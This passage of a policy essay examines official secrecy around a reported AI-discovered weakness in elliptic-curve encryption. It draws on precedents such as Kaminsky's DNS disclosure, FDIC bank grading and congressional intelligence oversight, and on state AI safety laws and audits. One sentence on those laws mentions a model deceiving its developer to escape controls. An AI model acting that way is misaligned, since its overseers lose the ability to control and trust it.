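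Other investors gained from the alarm. Tangermann reported on December 3 that Cloudflare's shares had jumped by more than 10 percent and Anthropic's by more than 5 percent. Prince, who had told people not to ignore the warning, led Cloudflare, so his company gained from it. That is a reason to want the evidence from someone else, though it does not make him wrong.

### Reports up to December 8

On December 6, VandeHei reported that the companies and the government had been talking since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. VandeHei could not establish whether all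 of them did.

Reuters gave a stronger account the same day. According to Soghoian's summary, it reported that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for any work that continued, including security clearances for researchers and a "first look" for the government at their findings. To researchers in a lab, a request that their company obeyed might look much like an order to stop, so the two accounts may describe the same event. But they give quite different pictures of the government's power, which the public already had trouble judging because officials were reviewing unreleased models in private.

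According to Stone (2026), in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*, the New York Times reported on Monday, December 7, that the affected type of encryption involved elliptic curves, citing people familiar with the matter. One source thought that only a weaker version was exposed. The Times could not determine how severe the weakness was, and nobody had officially said which curves it affected. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has called a curve named BN254 insecure, but bitcoin uses a different one.

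EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the weakness in October and that OpenAI reproduced much of the result in November. "Reproduced" seems to conflict with the companies' own word, "separately", unless it means only that OpenAI reached the same result later. This matters for the argument about secrecy because, if OpenAI had no hint of what Anthropic had found, two laboratories discovered the same flaw within weeks of each other, and a third could do so soon.

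If the October date is right, Anthropic already knew about the flaw when it published the lattice papers on November 30. It said then that those results had no "practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". That was true, but many people wanted to know whether today's systems were safe from AI, and Anthropic had reason to think some were less safe than people believed.

| Claim in circulation | Verdict on December 8 | What the evidence shows |
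|---|---|---|
| AI has found weaknesses in encryption now in use | True | The US agencies and both companies confirmed it |
| The warning was about the lattice papers | False | Anthropic and OpenAI called the weaknesses unrelated |
| The weakness affects RSA | Probably false | The Financial Times reported that it does not, but no agency had said so |
| The weakness affects elliptic curves | Probably true | Unnamed sources told The New York Times, and the NSA's list fits |
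| Thieves can now take anyone's bitcoin | Unsupported | Nobody had shown that its curve was affected, or ruled it out |

### The case for not naming the algorithm

Coordinated disclosure is fairly simple when one company owns the flawed software and can repair it. But a flaw in widely used mathematics has to be fixed by the people who run millions of websites, phones, bank systems and factory controls, and nobody can tell all of them in confidence. Officials therefore had to choose between telling everyone, including attackers, and telling a few large companies.

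Secrecy gives organizations more time to replace the old encryption methods, which is a slow process. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew exactly what was wrong, expected it to take them until the first half of 2027. According to Matishak and Martin, federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to move the rest. If rivals learned enough to repeat the work next month, most of the world's systems would still be using the old methods.

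It is less clear how much naming the algorithm would help a rival. RSA and elliptic curves are the two main public-key methods protecting the web, so an adversary who learned that AI had weakened some encryption in common use could guess where to look. A government with many mathematicians could examine both, so naming the type of encryption would not have spared it much work. Official confirmation would still help if the companies are right that success depends on having enough computing power, because a rival would be more willing to pay for that computing if it knew the target was weak. Knowing the particular curve and the size of the weakness would help it more, and knowing the method would help it most.

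Anthropic and OpenAI weakened the case for secrecy by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, withholding the details cannot keep the flaw hidden for long either. Secrecy may still protect operators who can act within a few months, but those who need years would gain little if the flaw became known by summer.

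### The costs of silence

Suppose a hospital group has one system that uses RSA and another that uses elliptic curves, and can afford to replace only one this year. If it had no idea which method was weak, it would have to guess, and half the hospitals in this position would start with the wrong one. The Rupture Brief makes the general point that each operator must judge alone whether the companies' 2027 deadline applies to it. Large companies that officials had briefed, such as Cloudflare, did not have this problem.

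Officials can reply that everyone should replace both methods anyway, because quantum computers threaten both. The NSA also reduced the harm by offering a stopgap for systems that could not yet move, which was to use stronger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. A careful operator could follow that advice without knowing what was wrong. This was probably the best part of the government's disclosure, since it told people what to do while revealing little. But the advice was in technical guidance for military networks and their contractors, which few hospitals would have read.

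People who know that something is wrong, but not what, may also overreact. Soghoian fears a rush to replace encryption everywhere at once, without the years of planning and testing that went into repairing computers before the year 2000. Hurried changes can take important systems down. Stone thinks ordinary bitcoin holders do not need to move their coins yet and are in more danger from fraudsters offering to "migrate" them to safety.

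Reassurance also became harder to believe. In the last days of November, several people had told the public to calm down, and most of them were right about the claims they were answering. But someone who read on Tuesday that the rumors were overblown, and on Wednesday that AI had found weaknesses in current encryption, would probably not remember that the two reports were about different claims. When the agencies next say that there is no immediate threat, that reader has reason to ask what they are leaving out. Bitcoin's short recovery on December 5 fits this, though an afternoon's trading could have many causes.

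The people best placed to restore confidence could not speak publicly. As Soghoian understands it, those who knew the details had sworn to keep them secret and risked losing access to the most important event of their careers if they broke that promise. The public instead heard from people who were guessing and from a few insiders who hinted.

One new rumor may persist even after the weakness is made public. Wang suspects that the NSA has known of it since 2015 at the latest and kept quiet so that it could read other people's messages. The evidence is that in 2015 the agency left 256-bit curves off its list of algorithms approved for top secret information. That is weak evidence, because a cautious agency would want longer keys for its most valuable secrets even if it knew of no flaw. But the suspicion is not absurd, since the NSA both breaks codes and protects them, and Soghoian notes that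 only people with access to classified information can say what it knew. The public would learn almost nothing from a denial, because the agency would issue one whether or not it had known.

For that reason, Soghoian wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government, and wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to discuss the briefings. More briefings would mean more leaks, like that of the lattice paper's title in November. But that leak revealed the subject without the method. In December the subject came out within five days anyway, through unnamed sources who could not answer questions about it.

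## Rules that allow secrecy but require it to be justified

The people involved in the December 2026 warning disagreed about who should know, for how long, and who could vouch for the decision, but almost none of them argued that officials should publish everything at once. Political philosophers have discussed such questions since the eighteenth century, mostly in terms of legitimacy, meaning whether an authority has the right to decide. The experiments on transparency instead measured whether people accept a decision. Software companies, bank supervisors and legislatures have worked out practical rules for keeping secrets, and three US states have recently written such rules for AI developers.

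### Suspicion and power

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote an essay on publicity around 1790 with France's new legislature in mind. It calls secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" that should not be the system of a regular government. Bentham also thought that mystery always attracts suspicion, because people wonder why anyone with nothing to hide would hide. He added that this suspicion is rarely wrong, but that claim is too strong because it holds only if honest officials seldom keep quiet. The US Commerce Department, for example, keeps its "is informed" letters private whatever its motive.

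Critics of publicity complained that it rested on distrust. Bentham agreed, and replied that people should distrust those who hold great power and face great temptation to abuse it. According to Bruno's *Vigilance and Confidence*, Bentham thought trust and distrust go together, because people can more easily trust an official when they know that someone suspicious is watching.

Bentham allowed an assembly to suspend publicity when publicity would help an enemy, needlessly hurt innocent people or punish the guilty too harshly. The first exception covers an unrepaired security flaw. *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth* argues that he also favored secrecy that shields critics of government from retribution. OpenAI's directors had a similar reason for not quoting Murati's screenshots.

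Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1982) argues that individuals need some control over what others know about them to protect their plans, their property and their sense of who they are, but that people with power over others have to justify their secrecy. One reason is that secrecy makes power easier to abuse. Another is that it damages the judgment of those who keep the secret, because nobody outside can correct them. Her second reason fits Beijing in 2003, where officials hid the SARS figures even from the government.

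### A secret under a public rule

Bok argues that the powerful should justify their secrets, but a full justification would often reveal the secret. The political theorist Dennis Thompson took up this problem in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), arguing that democracy requires publicity but that some policies citizens want would fail if officials carried them out in the open.

Thompson considered two ways to reconcile secrecy with accountability. Officials can keep a secret for a time and account for it afterward, although by then the harm may be irreversible. Or citizens can debate the rule that permits the secret instead of the secret itself, which Thompson called second-order publicity. For example, drivers don't know which cars are unmarked police cars, but everyone can know that the police use them, debate the practice and vote to end it.

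Immanuel Kant proposed a related test in 1795, under which a policy is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test is hypothetical and applies to the principle behind an action, not to the action or its actual motives, so it leaves room for real secrecy. The principle "We withhold the details of a flaw until most people have repaired it" passes easily, but "We cite security whenever our evidence is weak" fails because announcing it would defeat its purpose. Officials can apply a hypothetical test privately and decide that they pass, whereas an actual debate about the rule is harder to manipulate.

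By Thompson's standard, the US government can defend classifying the hacking tests in its AI framework, since anyone can debate the rule that classifies them, but it can't defend withholding the framework itself. Citizens can't argue about which models officials may hold back if they can't read how the framework defines them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to release the framework. The letter accepted the aim of reviewing models but insisted that the review process be public.

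*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* uses the idea that political authority is content-independent, meaning that people have a duty to obey a law because of who made it, not because they agree with it. If that is right, a decision may bind people who never see the reasons for it. This helps explain why Anthropic had to obey Lutnick's letter whether or not it was convinced. But a duty to comply doesn't give people a reason to believe the official account, and rumors depend on what people believe.

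### Watching the meeting or reading the reasons

In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge distinguishes transparency in process from transparency in rationale. The first means disclosing what happens in meetings, such as who argued for what. The second means publishing the reasons for a decision, the facts behind them and the procedure followed, which an authority can do while keeping its meetings closed.

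She thinks disclosing the reasons for decisions is often enough when voters have chosen a representative who already shares their aims. The representative explains decisions or discusses them with voters, who don't need to rely on monitoring and punishment. People also find it harder to admit doubt or change their minds when they bargain under constant monitoring. De Fine Licht's experiments are consistent with her view, since careful explanations won acceptance for decisions made behind closed doors.

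A confidential safety decision doesn't fully fit this, because its reasons are what must stay secret. But Mansbridge counts the procedure as part of the rationale, and an authority can usually publish its procedure even when it can't describe the danger. Her argument for relying on explanations also assumes that people think the decision-maker shares their aims. Someone who believes that an AI developer delays models for publicity will want more than the developer's account of its own procedure.

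### Thirteen days in July 2008

In coordinated disclosure, those who can fix a flaw hear of it first, and it is kept secret from everyone else for a limited time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University gives 45. Both publish their rules, so outsiders know that the secrecy is temporary even though they don't know what is being kept secret.

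In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which turns names like example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. When a server looked up a name, it attached a random number to its query, one of 65,536 possibilities, and accepted the first reply with the same number. An attacker could send forged replies with guessed numbers, but if the true reply arrived first, the server stored it, often for a day, and the attacker had to wait before trying again. Kaminsky realized that an attacker could avoid the wait by asking for names that didn't exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. If the server accepted a forged reply for any of these names, the attacker could redirect all of example.com.

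Suppose an attacker can make 100 guesses before each true reply arrives, and so wins about one race in 655. Winning takes nearly two years at one race a day, but about a minute at ten races a second. The repair made each server also choose at random which of its roughly 64,000 ports, or numbered channels, to send the question from. The attack at ten races a second then takes about seven weeks.

Kaminsky met engineers from the affected organizations privately in March, and on July 8 many of those organizations released repairs together. He told everyone to install them, promised to explain the flaw at a conference on August 6, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public until then. Some experts suspected that he was presenting an old problem as new. He explained the flaw by telephone to two of the doubters, Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi, who then vouched for him. Anthropic's cryptographers'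 review group did much the same job in November 2026.

On July 21, 13 days into a planned 29 days of secrecy, another researcher, Halvar Flake, published a guess that was essentially right. Ptacek's company, Matasano, had written its own explanation to publish later and posted it by mistake the same day. It soon removed the post, but other people had copied it, and working attack code was public within two days.

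Those days were still useful. Of the people who checked their servers on Kaminsky's website, 86 percent were vulnerable in the first days after the announcement and 52 percent soon after the leak. Visitors to the site were not a random sample, and the leak probably frightened some people into acting. But the defenders had a head start because the repair was ready before anyone announced the problem. No such repair exists for the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December 2026, so it is much harder to choose a safe date to publish the details.

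### Counting banks without naming them

Kaminsky's secrecy was temporary, but bank supervisors keep some information secret indefinitely. US examiners grade each bank from 1 to 5, and federal rules forbid the bank to disclose its grade. Every quarter the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, publishes the number and combined assets of "problem banks", those graded 4 or 5. It doesn't name them, because depositors who saw their bank on the list might withdraw their money and cause a bank to fail that would otherwise have recovered.

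Even totals reveal something about individual banks. At the end of March 2008 the FDIC counted 90 problem banks with about $26 billion in assets. IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, had about $32 billion, so anyone could work out that it was not among them. IndyMac failed on July 11. The total the FDIC published for June was $78 billion, including IndyMac's $32 billion. A depositor who had done the arithmetic in the spring would have been falsely reassured, because the examiners had not yet recognized how weak the bank was.

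The same case also shows the danger of voicing doubts publicly. In late June, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter questioning IndyMac's health, and depositors withdrew about $1.3 billion over the next eleven business days. The bank's regulator blamed him for the failure, but the Treasury's inspector general later traced the failure mainly to the bank's risky lending.

When a bank failure costs the insurance fund enough money, an inspector general must review what the supervisors did and publish the findings. The public then learns how examiners handled the bank, which gives examiners a reason to be careful while their work is still confidential.

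US officials could publish similar counts of the AI models they review, delay and reject. That would answer some of the questions raised by VandeHei's report that they had quietly stopped several models. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a count of one would lead people to guess which company it was. The FDIC insured about 8,500 banks in 2008, so a count of 90 didn't identify any of them. A yearly count of AI models, covering several companies and published some months late, would make guessing harder.

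### Senators who know but cannot tell

Each house of the US Congress has had an intelligence committee since the 1970s, when investigations found that intelligence agencies had been spying on Americans. By law the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. Members can question officials, write laws and cut budgets, but they can't freely tell voters what they learn.

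Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records. In 2011 he warned the Senate that people would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not describe the interpretation. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Three months later, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the answer was wrong.

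The committees had done their job in a narrow sense, since they knew of the program and most members accepted it. But the government's reading of the law behind the program was also secret, because the court that approved it met in private. Citizens could read the Patriot Act and still not know what it allowed, so the arrangement failed Thompson's standard.

A closed committee also loses some advantages of an open legislature. An Independent Institute review of Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government* lists two of them, along with the drawbacks of openness. Openness lets citizens of different backgrounds check whether anyone is representing them, and it may stop special interests from capturing the decision.

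### What three states require of AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have each tried to combine public safety documents with confidential reports to the state. The measures are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which revised the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

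| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Can the public request incident reports? | No | No | No |
| First anonymized summary of incidents due | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |

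The rule on redactions is nearly identical in all three. A developer may black out parts of its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. Readers should therefore see an explanation with each redaction. In the Flight 800 experiments, an explanation of that kind did not remove the suspicion, but those participants had no prospect of anyone ever checking the missing text.

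California's lawmakers came close to applying Thompson's idea literally. The state's constitution requires them to justify any law that limits access to official records, so the act ends with a finding that disclosing incident reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The drafts are public too, so Californians can see what legislators changed. The California Assembly analyzed an earlier version that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law requires none. According to another analysis by the California Legislature, amendments replaced public risk assessments of models used only inside a company with confidential summaries for the state.

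Developers may often stay silent, but all three laws forbid them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they speak reasonably and in good faith. Catastrophic risk here means roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

The laws have a gap that affects confidential safety decisions. A "critical safety incident" means harm that has already happened, with one exception for a model that deceives its developer to escape controls outside a test. A dangerous ability that researchers discover in the laboratory is not an incident, so the deadlines don't apply. A developer must publish its risk assessments when it releases a model, but it doesn't have to publish them if it decides not to release the model.

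### Auditors who see the full text

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including the safety framework the developer wrote. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result.

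The auditor may see the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on its premises, forbid copies and limit note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act exempts any unredacted copy that the state agency or the attorney general may hold from public requests, yet it entitles them only to a redacted copy, so the auditor could know more than the regulator.

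On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. None of the layers Mascellino describes includes a report to the public.

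The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order is also awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they are supposed to check.

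### A delay the developer cannot explain

Suppose a developer has announced a March 1 release for a model. On February 1 its testers find that the model can write working attacks on one brand of controller, a device that thousands of water plants use to measure out chlorine. The manufacturer needs about five months to repair the controllers. Naming the brand would tell attackers where to look, and even mentioning water would greatly narrow their search.

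The developer could give different people different parts of the truth at different times.

| Date | The public | The auditor | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February 4 | Nothing yet | The test records, on the developer's premises | The hazard, the evidence and the brand, so that it can help the manufacturer |
| February 8 | The delay, the general kind of danger, why the details are secret and the date of the next update | The draft announcement, to compare with the records | The same draft |
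| April 8 | The auditor's short finding on whether the hazard is real and the secrecy still necessary | Evidence of progress | The manufacturer's progress |
| August 1 | The hazard and the main results, or a new date and the reason for it | The final account, to compare with the records | The final account, in time to object |

On February 8 the developer could announce that the model might help someone cause serious physical harm, that the danger was misuse rather than the model disobeying instructions, and that nobody was known to have been harmed. Those facts would rule out the most alarming stories but would still fit hundreds of possible targets. The announcement has to come well before March 1, because missing the release date without explanation would encourage people to guess the reason.

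The developer also needs to decide in advance which questions it will answer, or next time it will face the same difficulty Anthropic faced after Amodei denied that there had been an incident. It could publish a short list of questions that it will answer after every delay, leaving out any that a nondisclosure agreement might one day prevent it from answering, such as whether a government ordered the delay.

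Existing law would require very little of this. Without a release, the developer doesn't have to publish a report, and without harm, it has no incident to report within 72 hours. If it uses the model internally, it would have to include any resulting catastrophic risk in a confidential summary, normally sent every three months. An auditor under the Illinois act might not reach the matter until the following year. But if the developer blamed the delay on a need for "polish", it could break the ban on misleading statements. The example therefore depends on the developer's own promises, which are most useful if it makes them before it has anything to hide.

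The hardest moment would come on August 1 if the manufacturer was late. Kaminsky's experience suggests that someone might have worked out the answer by then, so each extension would give less protection than the last. The auditor should judge whether the secret is still worth keeping, because the auditor isn't selling a release or defending a faulty controller.

### Do outsiders still have to trust someone?

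Under every arrangement above, the public has to believe an auditor, a regulator or a committee that has seen things the public hasn't. Even Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI audits, raises this problem in *Schellman CEO*, asking of the White House accord, "Who audits the AI auditors?"

How much an overseer's approval should reassure people depends partly on how likely the overseer is to object. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a developer's secret hazard is real or an excuse. If an auditor would confirm 95 of 100 real hazards but also 20 of 100 excuses, the auditor's approval should raise her estimate that the hazard is real from 50 to 83 percent. If the auditor wants next year's contract and would approve 80 of 100 excuses, her estimate should rise to only 54 percent. The Illinois rules on fees and financial interests encourage auditors to be strict, but developers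 there still choose and pay them. Having a regulator assign auditors to developers would further reduce the incentive to approve excuses.

Financial auditing faced the problem of who checks the auditors after Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2002, Congress created a board that inspects the auditors of public companies and publishes part of its findings. That adds another body to trust, but it doesn't require an endless series of them, because each added body has less to keep secret. Inspecting an auditor mostly means checking who paid it, what it asked to see and how often it objected, and most of that can be public.

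People can also judge overseers by their record once old secrets come out. In 2011 nobody outside government could tell whether Wyden's warning was serious. After 2013, people knew that it was, and that Clapper's denial was unreliable. Receivers in Jin's laboratory game lacked this kind of feedback when they misjudged what silence meant. An end date on secrecy therefore lets the public find out later whether the overseers deserved their trust. If nobody ever reveals the secret, as with the grades of banks that survive, people learn about the supervisors only from the banks that fail.

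It helps to choose overseers who would gain from exposing a false claim. Kaminsky's two doubters persuaded people partly because they had doubted him in public. Employees are another check, and California and Illinois protect safety staff who report dangers, though mainly when they report to officials or managers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's act has no such provisions. Adding overseers also makes leaks more likely, since any of them might post a draft by mistake, as Matasano did.

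None of this will persuade someone who thinks the auditors, regulators and critics are colluding. For everyone else, much depends on whether an overseer can disagree publicly. Wyden could only hint, and his hints were easy to ignore. If the rules had let him say that he had seen the legal interpretation and believed it went beyond what the public would read in the law, voters would have known to ask about it two years earlier, and he would have revealed nothing about how the NSA worked.
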